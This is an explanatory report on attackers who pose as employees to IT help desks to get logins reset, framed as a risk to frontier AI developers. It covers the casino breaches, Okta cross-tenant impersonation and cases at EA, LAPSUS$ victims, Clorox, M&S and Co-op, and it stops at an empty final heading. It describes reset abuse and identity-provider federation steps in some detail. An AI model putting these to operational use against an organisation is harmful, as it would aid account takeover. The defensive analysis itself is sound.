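# IT help desk social engineering as a route into frontier AI developers

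## What can an IT help desk do to an employee's account?

An IT help desk is the team that employees contact when a computer, an application or a login stops working. It routinely lets locked-out employees back into their accounts by resetting a password or replacing the phone or security key they log in with. Since at least 2021, intruders have broken into large companies by contacting the help desk, posing as an employee and asking for a reset. The casino breaches of 2023 are the best-known cases. Employees of frontier AI developers, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, also lose their phones and need a way back into their accounts. What an intruder gains from a reset depends on how those employees log in.

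### How an employee logs in

Large companies usually use single sign-on (SSO) rather than giving staff a separate password for every application. An employee logs in once to an identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, which checks logins for all of the company's applications. The employee can then open mail, file storage, chat and the rest without logging in again. *Okta*, a page in the software company GitLab's public staff handbook, describes a typical case. GitLab's employees reach more than 80 cloud applications from one dashboard, and every employee must log in with either biometrics or a YubiKey, a brand of hardware security key. GitLab.com, the company's own product, is an exception because it requires a separate second proof of identity after the Okta login.

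That second proof is multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs something besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a fingerprint. *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, ranks the forms of MFA by how well they withstand known attacks. Codes sent by text message rank last. Codes from an app do better, but an employee can still type one into a fake login page along with the password, and the intruder who runs the page can use both immediately.

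Phishing-resistant authenticators, such as security keys and passkeys (the same kind of secret, stored on a phone or laptop), rank highest. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US government's technical standard for logins, a code that a person types never counts as phishing-resistant. Nothing ties the code to the page where the person typed it, so an impostor can pass it on to the real site. A security key's secret is tied to the real site's domain name, so the key can't produce a valid response on a look-alike domain, even if the employee is fooled. The key also shows no code that someone could read out over the phone.

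After the identity provider accepts a login, the employee's browser stores a token, a short-lived secret that keeps the session open so the employee doesn't have to touch a security key for each action. Anyone who copies the token can use the session until it expires or an administrator ends it.

### What the agent can change

Companies that use Okta can give help desk staff a ready-made role. According to Okta's *Help desk administrators*, staff in this role can reset passwords and MFA, unlock accounts, end users' sessions and view user profiles. They cannot create or delete users, assign anyone to an application, or see users outside the groups the company has assigned to them.

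This cautious design limits what a careless or dishonest agent can do directly. It does much less against an impostor, who can use the employee's existing account and permissions. Microsoft classes the corresponding Entra role, Helpdesk Administrator, as privileged, meaning that an account with this role can change other accounts, systems or security settings. It warns that whoever changes a user's password may be able to take on that user's identity and permissions. In one of Microsoft's examples, a person using the account of an employee who owns an application could replace the application's own credentials and then act as the application, with rights that no help desk agent holds.

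Microsoft limits which users' passwords a help desk agent can reset, based on each user's role. But its list of sensitive targets includes executives, lawyers and HR staff who are not administrators. Researchers at AI developers would often also be sensitive targets without being administrators.

### A call about a lost security key

The two processes that matter in such a call are enrollment, which registers a new login device or method to an account, and account recovery, which restores access for someone who has lost the password or device they need. An employee who still has a second working device can skip recovery by logging in with it and enrolling the replacement herself. NIST therefore wants organisations to encourage each person to have at least two separate means of login.

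An engineer who loses her only security key first has to find a way to reach the help desk. At the digital agency DEPT, the ticket system requires a login, so DEPT's *Need help signing in?* tells locked-out staff to have their manager open a ticket, or to bring a laptop or photo ID to an office. DEPT refuses reset requests from personal email addresses, but GitLab's *Okta User Lockout (Password or 2FA) Guide* lets an employee without access to work email write from the personal address in her HR record. She must then verify her identity.

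The agent looks up the employee's record and verifies the caller's identity. Under Samuel Merritt University's *Identity Verification for Account Management, Access and Password Resets*, technicians use a name, an email address and an ID number only to find the record. They then verify identity on a video call by comparing the name on a government ID with the record and its photo with the face on camera. If the directory marks the employee as high risk, they pass the case to an onsite team. Bowdoin's *Set Up Okta Verify on a New Phone* also rules out verification by email or phone alone. Other help desks accept less, such as a birth date and an employee number given over the phone.

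Next, according to an unofficial guide for Entra help desks by techbrandon, the agent usually checks whether the user has another passkey registered and, if not, issues a temporary pass. Microsoft's *Configure Temporary Access Pass to register passwordless authentication methods* describes the pass as a code of eight or more characters that works for one hour by default, though a company can allow anything from ten minutes to 30 days. The agent sees the code once and gives it to the caller, who signs in with it, without the password or the old key, and enrolls a new key. The agent then deletes the lost key from the account, wipes the lost device if that applies, and logs the incident. Any session the caller opened with the pass ends when the pass expires, but the new key keeps working and becomes the engineer's usual way to sign in.

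In Okta, a locked-out employee cannot reset her own MFA, a restriction meant to keep intruders out, so an administrator, such as a help desk agent, has to clear the old device. Okta then prompts the user to enroll a new device at the next login, with no time limit. In a simple set-up, only the password protects the account until then, and the same agent can also reset the password.

Either way, the caller can now open whatever the engineer could open through SSO, without breaking into each application separately. *Why Attackers Are Bypassing Phishing Emails and Targeting Identity Instead*, from the security firm LevelBlue, lists applications that intruders commonly reach this way, including Microsoft 365, Slack, Salesforce, HR platforms and the portals through which staff connect to the company network.

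If the caller was an impostor, the real engineer may learn of it from a notification. NIST requires a notice to the account holder after every enrollment and account recovery, with instructions for what to do if they did not request it. The notice helps if the engineer reads it before the intruder has finished.

### Two directions of impersonation

In help desk impersonation, an attacker poses as an employee and gets the company's IT support to reset that employee's login. For example, the attacker calls a bank's help desk, gives the name of an accountant there and reports a lost phone, and the agent resets the accountant's MFA. In IT support impersonation, the attacker instead calls the accountant, claims to be from IT support, and gets him to read out the code on his phone. Both are forms of vishing (phishing by voice call), and people often treat them as the same thing. LevelBlue calls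 both "Okta vishing".

A May 2025 news story confused criminals who pose as employees to the help desk with criminals who pose as the help desk to employees. After attacks on British retailers, *Incidents impacting retailers*, by Ellison and Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urged companies to review how their help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with escalated privileges. This advice addresses the first kind of attack, but the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reported a warning about the second. A reader who acted on the headline would have trained employees to distrust calls from IT and left the reset process unchanged.

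Specialists distinguish attackers who pose as IT staff from attackers who pose as employees to the help desk. *Scattered Spider* (2023), a joint FBI and CISA advisory on a criminal group that uses both methods, lists them separately. The agencies did not add the entry on posing as employees to get passwords and MFA reset until their July 2025 update. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, also has a scenario for each method. In one, a fake IT technician persuades the victim to run malware disguised as a security update. In the other, help desk staff reset the victim's MFA and the attacker enrolls a device.

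A different control fails in each case. In IT support impersonation, the employee gives something away, most often a code, and a phishing-resistant authenticator removes the code. It does not stop an employee from installing remote-access software at a false technician's request, a tactic the FBI and CISA also report. In help desk impersonation, the employee does nothing and may not know about the attack. The control that fails is the help desk agent's check of the caller's identity, which does not involve the employee's authenticator.

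### An account is as strong as its weakest way in

In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) turn this rule into a calculation. They represent an account as a graph of the ways into it and score each login method: low for things a person knows, such as a password or PIN; medium for codes from an app or text message; and high for hardware such as a security key. If a login requires several proofs, it takes the highest score among them, because an intruder must get past the hardest one. If any one of several ways in is enough, the account takes the lowest score, because an intruder can choose the easiest.

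Take an engineer who logs in with a password and a hardware security key, at a company whose help desk will replace the key for a caller who knows her birth date and employee number. On this scale both of those facts score low, so the account scores

$$\min\big(\max(\text{low},\text{high}),\ \max(\text{low},\text{low})\big)=\min(\text{high},\text{low})=\text{low}.$$

The key's strength doesn't protect against that caller, but it still protects fully against someone who only runs a fake login page, so the rule is not a reason to avoid buying security keys. The scale is also crude. Two low-rated proofs together score no higher than one, and the scale has no entry for a photo ID held up on a video call. Büttner and Gruschka applied it to the Google and Apple accounts of 185 people, but left out Apple's recovery through customer service because their graphs could not easily model it. The help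 desk example therefore extends their method to the kind of path they left out.

Few dispute the principle. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024), a study of recovery on consumer websites, also concludes that recovery needs as much protection as login, because attackers can use recovery to get around login. Nik Kale, an engineer, applies the principle to companies in SC Media's *Attackers stopped fighting MFA* (2026). He reports that every deployment of security keys he has audited had a fallback for lost devices and new staff, and that a person always ran it. That is one engineer's experience, but GitLab, DEPT, Bowdoin and Samuel Merritt University all have such a fallback, and it is hard to see how a large employer could do without one. Büttner and Gruschka found that many users would lose access to their accounts if they lost a single device.

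### Why help desks grant resets

Most people who ask for a reset are who they claim to be, and they cannot work until they get it. If an agent turns away a genuine employee, the employee and perhaps their manager will complain the same day, whereas a reset given to an impostor looks like any other closed ticket. Managers add to the pressure when they judge help desks by how fast they resolve problems. LevelBlue lists this incentive among the causes of these attacks, along with remote work, which has made login trouble an ordinary reason to call.

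Help desk agents also have little basis for recognizing a caller. In a company of twenty thousand people, nobody on the help desk knows an engineer's voice, and an outside contractor's staff may never have met a single employee. Outsourcing is common enough that Okta names outside vendors among the intended users of its help desk role, and the FBI and CISA describe Scattered Spider as a group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Its members make several calls, first to learn what a reset requires and then to collect the details for a particular employee, so each agent hears what sounds like a routine question.

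Kale concludes that the problem is the help desk's procedure, not negligence. The agent follows the procedure, which lets them create a trusted login based on a conversation alone. He thinks more training helps but doesn't change this.

### What an intruder would want from a frontier AI developer

The FBI and CISA report that after Scattered Spider's members take over accounts in single sign-on (SSO) environments, they search the company's SharePoint sites, look for stored credentials, copy source code and move into its cloud servers. At a frontier AI developer, the same search would bring them close to some unusual assets.

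The best-known targets are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's monitoring, and the developer cannot take them back. Developers put extra protections around weights, so an ordinary employee's account may not have access to them. An intruder who controls the training infrastructure, meaning the clusters of AI chips and the software that assigns work to them, could steal computing time, sabotage a training run or tamper with the resulting model.

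Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. They are probably the most exposed to a single reset granted to an attacker, because much of this knowledge sits in code, design documents and chat threads that ordinary staff can usually open through SSO.

CISA notes that an intruder with a system administrator's account may be able to reach any system and any data in the organisation. Help desk agents also hold privileged accounts, and CISA suggests both groups as good candidates to receive phishing-resistant MFA first.

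## What happened in the casino breaches of 2023?

In August and September 2023, intruders broke into two of the largest casino operators in the United States, Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts International. Caesars lost a customer database, reportedly paid the intruders, and kept its casinos running. MGM reportedly refused to pay, and its guests faced malfunctioning slot machines, room keys and card payments for more than a week.

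The sources for these events vary a lot in quality. The most reliable are the filings both companies made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because a false statement there can bring legal action. But the filings are short and leave out nearly everything about how the intruders got in. Named executives and prosecutors have given some of the missing details, and press reports based on unnamed people give more. The attackers also published an account while they were trying to make MGM pay.

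### Caesars: a vendor, then a database

Caesars told the Maine Attorney General that intruders got into its network on 18 August, after a social engineering attack (one that deceives people instead of breaking software) on an outsourced IT support vendor. The company noticed suspicious activity the next day, according to the *Notice of Data Security Incident* that its lawyer sent to Maryland's attorney general (Kim, 2023). Caesars wrote that it responded quickly with containment measures, but by its own dating the intruders began copying data on about 23 August, four days after it noticed the activity. Either the measures missed some of the intruders' access or the intruders found a way back in, and the notices don't show which.

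On 7 September Caesars established that the stolen files included its loyalty program database, with driver's license and Social Security numbers for many members. Kim put the number of Maryland residents in the database at about 881,819, roughly one in seven people in the state. The company disclosed the breach on 14 September in Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice that US companies use to tell investors about major events. It had found no evidence that the intruders took passwords, bank details or payment card data, and it reported no disruption to its casinos or gambling apps. These documents give no sign that the intruders encrypted any systems, so this looks like theft followed by extortion.

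In its filing, Caesars did not name the vendor or the security control that failed there, and wrote only that it had taken steps to ensure that the vendor put corrective measures in place. An attack on an IT support contractor fits help desk impersonation well, but the filing alone doesn't establish that anyone asked for a reset.

### MGM: the "ten-minute call" and the shutdown

MGM issued a press release about a "cybersecurity issue" on 12 September and notified the SEC early the next morning, in a filing recorded in Board Cybersecurity's *2023-09-13 MGM Resorts International Cybersecurity Incident* (2023). In the release, MGM wrote that it had shut down some of its systems to protect them, but it did not explain how the intruders had got in.

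The best-known explanation of the MGM breach came from vx-underground, a group that collects malware samples. On the day of MGM's press release, it posted on X that the ransomware gang ALPHV, also called BlackCat, had found an MGM employee on LinkedIn, called the help desk and breached the company through a ten-minute conversation. MGM's filings do not confirm any of this. Two days later, ALPHV denied having claimed the attack before that day, publicly or privately, so the origin of the story is unclear.

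After a teenager surrendered to police in Las Vegas in 2025, the Tennessee broadcaster WDEF reported in *Las Vegas Teen Arrested For $100 Million Casino Cyberattack* that he had done the LinkedIn search and made the ten-minute call. But according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the authorities had not described what he allegedly did.

A call of some kind is still likely. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told Reuters in September 2023 that five Okta customers, MGM and Caesars among them, had fallen victim to ALPHV and Scattered Spider since August. Okta had just warned of a series of help desk calls targeting its customers. The final call may even have lasted about ten minutes, but that figure would leave out the group's earlier preparatory calls.

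The main source for the next stages is the attackers. ALPHV claimed in a statement on its website on 14 September that it had held the highest administrator rights in both MGM's Okta and its Microsoft cloud. It wrote that MGM had shut down the servers linking Okta to the company's internal directory after finding the intruders capturing passwords there. On 11 September, after failing to get MGM to talk, the intruders encrypted more than 100 hypervisors. A hypervisor is a machine that runs many virtual servers, so encrypting one takes them all down.

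ALPHV had a reason to exaggerate, since a victim who believes the intruders are still inside is more likely to pay. But part of its account matches what MGM disclosed. MGM confirmed it had shut systems down and later told customers that the intruders had obtained their data on 11 September. The data included names, contact details, dates of birth and driver's license numbers of people who had done business with MGM before March 2019, and a smaller number of Social Security and passport numbers. MGM has not confirmed ALPHV's claim to have had top administrator rights.

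The damage from the encryption is hard to separate from the damage from MGM's own shutdown. WDEF reported that the hacker cancelled reservations and switched off slot machines, but ALPHV denied tampering with the slot machines. A casino that cuts off its login servers to trap an intruder will also lose systems that depend on them.

MGM announced on 20 September that its hotels and casinos were operating normally. In early October it was still restoring some customer systems and expected to finish within days, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *MGM cyberattack compromised personal information, cost company at least $110 million*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that MGM's chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, apologised to customers and told them the company had no evidence that the compromised data had been used for identity theft or account fraud.

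### How one reset opened a whole company

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023), a warning first published around 1 September, covers attacks on several US customers between 29 July and 19 August. In each, the caller asked the IT service desk to remove every MFA method from the account of a Super Administrator. This is the most powerful role in Okta, whereas an engineer's account opens only the applications that the engineer uses.

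The callers appeared to already have the administrator's password, or to be able to interfere with the internal directory that checked it. MFA was therefore the last barrier, and the help desk removed it. The agent's identity check failed to catch the impostor, and the company's access controls let its ordinary service desk reset the logins of its top administrators. On 9 September, Okta added advice to remove help desks' access to such administrators' accounts.

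Once inside, the intruders gave other accounts higher privileges and reset the login devices of existing administrators. In some cases they also removed the two-factor login requirement. They then used a technique that Okta considered new.

Applications behind SSO rely on the identity provider to verify who has logged in. An identity provider can also rely on another provider to do this, which is called inbound federation. After a merger, for example, it lets staff of the acquired company keep logging in with their old accounts. Okta lets only its highest administrator roles set this up, or a custom role to which a company delegates the permission.

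With that power, the intruders connected their own identity provider to the victim's Okta. They then changed the username of an account in that provider to match a real employee's. When they logged in with that account, the victim's Okta treated them as the employee and gave them access to the employee's applications. They could repeat this for other employees.

That is why controlling the identity provider is much worse than controlling one account. The intruders needed no more calls or passwords. Even the best security key would not have protected an employee, because the false login never went through it. Returning the administrator's account to its owner would not have ended the intrusion, because the second identity provider and the promoted accounts would have remained. Okta logs the creation of an identity provider, which is rare, so a company could have caught this step, but only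 if it had set an alert for it.

Whether the attackers used this exact technique at MGM is less certain than much of the coverage suggests. *Okta cross-tenant impersonation*, from the security firm Expel, describes it as the method behind the MGM ransomware but doesn't explain how Expel knows this. The dates Okta gave for the attacks end three weeks before MGM's shutdown, on the day Caesars noticed its intruders. Bradbury's statement ties both casinos to the same groups, and ALPHV claimed the same level of access at MGM. This is good circumstantial evidence that the attackers got a top administrator's account reset. The evidence that they used a second identity provider at either casino is weaker.

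### What it cost, and whether to pay

MGM Resorts estimated in October 2023 that the attack had cost it about $100 million in earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation, amortization and rent. Its hotels were 88% full in September, against 93% a year earlier. The company reported less than $10 million in one-time costs, such as consulting and legal fees, and expected its insurance to cover the losses. By early 2025 it had agreed to pay $45 million to settle class actions over this breach and one in 2019.

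At a hearing in September 2025, Chief Deputy District Attorney Summer Clarke put MGM's damages at about $200 million, twice the earlier figure, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Judge orders release of teen accused in Las Vegas casino cyberattacks* (2025). She may have been counting lost revenue rather than lost earnings. CoStar, a property data company, reported that MGM's Las Vegas revenue in the third quarter of 2023 was $195 million lower than a year before and that July and August had been flat, which would put nearly the whole fall in September. Hotel occupancy recovered to 95% in October, so the lasting commercial damage seems to have been small.

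Caesars did not mention a ransom in its filing. It said it had taken steps to ensure that the intruders deleted the data, but warned that "we cannot guarantee this result." The Wall Street Journal reported that the intruders demanded $30 million and that Caesars paid about half, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Two years later Clarke told the court that Caesars had paid $15 million. A prosecutor's statement in open court is better evidence than an unnamed source, and the two agree, so the figure is probably right. Caesars told investors that it did not expect a material effect on its finances.

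MGM took the other course. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that it had refused to pay.

I don't think Caesars' $15 million payment and MGM's $100 million loss show that paying a ransom is cheaper. Caesars' systems were working when it paid. MGM's were already down, partly by its own decision, and a decryption tool would not have spared it from rebuilding logins that an intruder might still control. Paying sooner might have prevented the encryption, if ALPHV's account of failed contact is true, but MGM would then have had to negotiate with people who were still inside its network.

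Caesars paid for a promise to delete the stolen data but had no way to check that the intruders kept it. By October 2023 it had reported no sign that the data had spread, but the intruders could still have had a copy. A frontier AI developer would face the same problem if its model weights or research documents were stolen. Backups can restore encrypted systems, but they can't remove a copy that someone else holds.

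Ransom payments also fund further attacks. Clarke told the court that the teenage suspect probably still had about $1.8 million in bitcoin from the casino attacks.

### Who Scattered Spider are

Scattered Spider is the name security researchers gave to a loose set of English-speaking criminals, many of them teenagers when they started. Las Vegas police listed Octo Tempest, UNC3944 and 0ktapus as other names for the group. In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op (Krebs, 2025, *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*).

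Several of the people whom prosecutors link to the group started in SIM swapping, in which a thief moves a victim's phone number to a device they control to receive the victim's login codes. Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*, reports prosecutors' allegations that one of them, Thalha Jubair of London, helped run a Telegram channel whose members tricked phone company employees into giving up their logins, then sold number transfers as a service. Krebs also linked Jubair, at 15, to an online persona that used hacked police email accounts to send technology companies fake emergency requests for user data.

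In the summer of 2022 the group texted links to fake login pages to employees of hundreds of companies, and got into more than 130 organisations, including LastPass, DoorDash and Mailchimp. It posed as IT support, claiming to write from the employee's company or its IT contractor. By the time of the casino breaches the group had turned to impersonating employees instead.

The group did not need to write its own ransomware. Sellers such as ALPHV provide the encryption software, a website for publishing stolen data and a channel for negotiation, and take a share of each ransom. The affiliate who breaks in usually keeps most of it. The FBI and CISA link Scattered Spider to ALPHV and later to another seller, DragonForce. The arrangement suited both sides because fluent English and knowledge of how American offices work help a great deal on a call to a help desk, and neither requires skill at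 writing malware.

It also means that the account of the MGM attack posted on ALPHV's website came from the seller. In it, ALPHV dismissed reports blaming teenagers from the US and UK as rumours. Police have since arrested teenagers in both countries in connection with the casino attacks.

### Arrests, charges and sentences

American and British courts have sentenced seven people whom the authorities or the press link to the group, but none of the sentences was for the casino breaches.

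The largest American case ended on 17 November 2026, when a judge in California sentenced Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, to six years in prison. According to the US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026), he and others broke into at least a dozen companies through text-message phishing and stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) lists the MGM attack among the charges, but this looks like a mistake, because the conspiracy Buchanan admitted to ended in April 2023, five months before MGM's systems went down.

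In Britain, Jubair and Owen Flowers pleaded guilty in June 2026 to a 2024 attack on Transport for London, the city's public transport authority. The National Crime Agency called the case the largest cybercrime prosecution brought before the UK courts. Krebs's unnamed sources say Flowers was the group member who gave anonymous interviews to the media after the casino breaches, but this has not been proven in court.

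| Person | Case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban, Florida | Text-message phishing and cryptocurrency theft | 10 years in prison, $13 million in restitution |
| Tyler Buchanan, Scotland | Same scheme | 6 years; restitution hearing due on 11 December |
| Ahmed Elbadawy and Evans Osiebo, Texas | Same scheme | 45 months each |
| Joel Evans, North Carolina | Same scheme | 2 years |
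| Owen Flowers, England | Transport for London; also admitted a conspiracy against two US healthcare providers | 5 years 6 months |
| Thalha Jubair, England | Transport for London | 5 years 6 months; US charges over 120 intrusions and at least $115 million in ransoms |
| Peter Stokes, US and Estonian citizen | Conspiracy, computer intrusion and fraud charges in Illinois | In US custody after extradition from Finland in June 2026, when last reported |
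| Unnamed teenager, Illinois | Casino breaches | Surrendered in September 2025; no reported verdict |

Stokes was 19 when Finland handed him over, according to Reuters' *Suspected member of “Scattered Spider” hacking group extradited to US from Finland* (2026).

Only the unnamed teenager's case deals directly with the casinos. He was 15 during the attacks, and the FBI searched his home in December 2023 and February 2025. The charges include extortion and using other people's personal information to impersonate them. A family court judge released him to his parents and allowed him internet access only for school or with a parent present, while prosecutors sought to try him as an adult. About two and a half years after the breaches, the Las Vegas station KTNV still described the move to adult court as a possibility.

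## Which other companies were breached through a help desk, and what failed?

Two years before the casino breaches, intruders stole the source code of FIFA 21, a football video game, after sending a chat message to the publisher's IT support. Similar requests have since let intruders into technology companies, a bleach manufacturer and two British retailers. The evidence ranges from testimony in Parliament to the intruders' own boasts.

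### Electronic Arts: a chat message and a game engine

Among the well-documented cases, Electronic Arts (EA) is the closest parallel to what a frontier AI developer would face, because the intruders wanted the company's intellectual property. They took the code for FIFA 21 and Frostbite, the engine behind Battlefield and several other EA games, along with internal development tools, and offered it all for sale on criminal forums. EA confirmed on 10 June 2021 that someone had stolen "a limited amount" of source code and tools (Vanian, 2021, *EA just suffered a major hack*).

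Most of what is known about the method comes from a representative of the hackers, who described it to Motherboard, Vice's technology site, and supplied screenshots of the chats. EA confirmed the outline of this account but not every detail.

The hackers paid $10 for a stolen cookie that held an employee's login session, which let them into EA's Slack, the company's internal chat. From there they told IT support that they had lost their phone, and asked for an MFA token to get into the corporate network. The hackers' representative claimed that this worked twice. Inside the network they found a service that EA's developers used to compile games, logged in to it and created a virtual machine, which showed them more of the network. They then got into another service and downloaded the code.

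The hackers described no identity check by IT support. The agent probably accepted a message from a colleague's Slack account as proof of identity because outsiders can't normally post there, but the cookie had let the hackers in. EA required a second proof of identity to enter its network, and its support staff gave that proof to someone who had only a Slack session.

The hackers claimed to have 780 gigabytes of data, and EA gave no figure in its statement. The company reported that the intruders took no player data and that it expected no effect on its games or its business. An AI developer would have more reason to worry about a similar theft, because a rival could use stolen training methods without leaving an obvious trace in its product. A game studio could hardly release a game built on a stolen engine without someone noticing.

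### LAPSUS$: answering the security questions

LAPSUS$ was an extortion group that stole data from several well-known companies in late 2021 and 2022, including Microsoft and Nvidia. In April 2022 it had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil, and some were minors.

In March 2022, Microsoft reported that the group's members sometimes called a company's help desk and tried to persuade the agent to reset a privileged account. They first collected details about the employee, such as profile pictures, and used a caller who sounded like a native English speaker. The caller could answer recovery questions about, for example, the employee's mother's maiden name or the first street they had lived on.

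The recovery question failed as a control because a correct answer shows only that the caller knows a fact about the employee, and other people often know it too. The failure did more damage because the group targeted top administrator rights in victims' cloud systems. Once it had those rights, it created new administrator accounts and removed all the others, which locked the company out of its own systems. It also joined victims' crisis calls to hear how they were responding.

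Besides calling help desks, LAPSUS$ bought stolen passwords, paid employees to approve logins and hijacked phone numbers. Sometimes it broke into an employee's personal email first, because many people use a personal address to recover a work account. Microsoft did not say how often the calls worked.

The fullest study of the group is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a US panel of government officials and private security experts that examined major cyberattacks, consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, though some victims declined to take part. It wrote that callers got help desks to reset accounts by using information they had gathered in advance, including answers to security questions. But the review cites Microsoft's post for this, so it is not independent confirmation of Microsoft's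 account.

The Board found that LAPSUS$ and related groups targeted several companies that run support desks for others and hold access to many clients' systems. In January 2022 an intruder trying to reach Okta's customers took over the computer of a support contractor who worked for one of Okta's outsourcers. Some of the clients the Board interviewed had never considered their outsourcers a security risk. The Board also found that most contracts did not clearly divide responsibility for preventing or responding to an attack, and that clients who kept their outsourcers struggled to verify that those companies met a decent standard.

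The Board recommended that contracts hold outsourcers to the same level of security as the client's own staff. It also wanted companies to require a fresh login with a phishing-resistant authenticator for each sensitive transaction, such as opening a sensitive customer record or gaining administrator rights. That would stop an attacker who has only a stolen password or session, but not one who has persuaded a help desk to enroll the attacker's own security key, because the attacker can use that key to pass every such prompt.

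The Board's most detailed advice on verifying callers was for phone companies, to prevent SIM swapping. If a customer can't produce strong proof of identity, the Board suggested waiting up to 24 hours so that the company can notify the account holder and give them time to object. It also suggested having customers show identity documents on a video call. A corporate help desk has nearly the same problem verifying a caller who reports a lost phone.

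### Clorox: the recorded calls

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, has sued Cognizant, the IT services company that had run its service desk, including password and MFA support, since 2013. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a Cognizant agent reset Okta access for a caller posing as an employee, and says the reset was recorded.

According to Cognitive Business News's summary of the complaint, Clorox's procedure for such requests was for the agent to direct the employee to a self-service password tool, or else confirm the manager's name and user ID before resetting anything. Both the employee and the manager were to get an email after a reset. Clorox alleges that the agents skipped all of these steps.

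Clorox's complaint includes three partial transcripts, according to a Reuters report carried in Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Cyber Daily describes one exchange in which the caller said he could not connect because he had no password, and the agent gave him one. Business Today (2025) reports two calls in the same employee's name and says the Okta password was reset at the end of the second. Clorox says Cognizant handed over the credentials with "no authentication questions asked," according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

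Even if the agents had followed the procedure, it might not have kept the caller out. An outsider can often find an employee's manager on LinkedIn and can get a user ID in an earlier call. The email to the manager was probably the better safeguard. The employee's copy might have gone to a mailbox that the intruder already controlled, but the manager would have learned of a reset that nobody on the team had requested.

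Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. That includes more than $49 million for repairing the damage, and most of the rest is revenue lost while shipments stalled and shop shelves stood empty. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Clorox also wants punitive damages and accuses Cognizant of making things worse by mishandling its response to the attack. CRN notes that several reports name Scattered Spider as the suspected attacker. Okta recorded help desk attacks on several US customers in the same weeks, which fits that suspicion but doesn't establish who made the calls.

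Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services," which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In the statement SecurityWeek published, Cognizant also called Clorox's internal security system "inept," but it did not dispute the transcripts. Its argument about who should have prevented the damage is partly persuasive, because a company that one password reset can paralyse has weaknesses of its own. Those weaknesses would not excuse an agent who gave a password to a stranger, though.

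Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court on 22 July 2025, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). In March 2026 the judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation and let most of the case continue, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The judge did not decide in that ruling whether the calls went as Clorox describes.

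### Marks & Spencer and Co-op: eight days apart

In April 2025 intruders breached two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) on the 17th and Co-op on the 25th. Executives of both companies answered questions in Parliament on 8 July.

M&S chairman Archie Norman told MPs that the intruders got in through "sophisticated impersonation," according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said they posed as a particular person, using that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. The entry also involved a third party, but Norman did not name it or describe its role.

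It is therefore unclear which control failed. Claims Journal's *M&S Says April Cyberattack Caused by Third-Party Impersonation* (2025) interpreted his words to mean that the intruders posed as one of the retailer's third-party users, such as a contractor with an M&S login. He could also have meant that a caller deceived an outsourced help desk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to review help desk resets after the attacks on retailers, so a reset is likely, but M&S has not publicly confirmed one.

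M&S noticed the intruders in the late afternoon of 19 April, the Saturday of the Easter weekend. It shut down many of its own systems to contain them and suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Norman said each week without online sales cost roughly £10 million in profit. The company estimated that it lost £300 million in profit from the whole attack, before insurance and other savings. Norman would not tell the committee whether M&S had paid a ransom.

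Norman stressed that M&S is hard to defend because about 50,000 people work on its systems and an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them. But if a help desk did grant a reset, far fewer people could have let the attacker in, because few of the 50,000 can reset someone else's login.

Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, gave the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee more detail. The intruders impersonated a colleague, answered security questions and got the account reset. They began to misuse it about an hour later, and Co-op's systems raised an alert within minutes. Microsoft had described impersonating a colleague to get an account reset three years earlier. Dominic Kendal-Ward, Co-op's general counsel, called the attack sophisticated, which may be true of its later stages.

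Co-op's staff spent the next day locking accounts, and on the Sunday they cut remote access. On the following Thursday, software still inside the network tried to contact a server belonging to the attackers, probably to fetch ransomware. Co-op blocked the connection, cut off all outside communication from that part of the network for about a week, and rebuilt around 40 core systems. By then the attackers had copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Kendal-Ward said that Co-op never communicated with the attackers or considered paying them.

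Co-op's shops stayed open, and its payment systems and online business kept running, because they sat on separate parts of the network. Its warehouses went back to paper, and some shops ran short of deliveries. M&S had older systems that were harder to separate, and the intruders were inside for two days before anyone noticed. Co-op's faster detection and divided network probably explain much of the difference. But both accounts come from the companies themselves, and the intruders may not have tried the same things at both.

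Details of the M&S attack did not reach Co-op in time to help its help desk. M&S went public on 22 April, three days before the intruders got the account reset at Co-op. Norman said M&S had given details to the National Cyber Security Centre so that it could alert other retailers. Elsey said Co-op learned how M&S had been attacked only after containing its own intruders, and until then knew from the press only that M&S was in trouble.

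### Payroll theft

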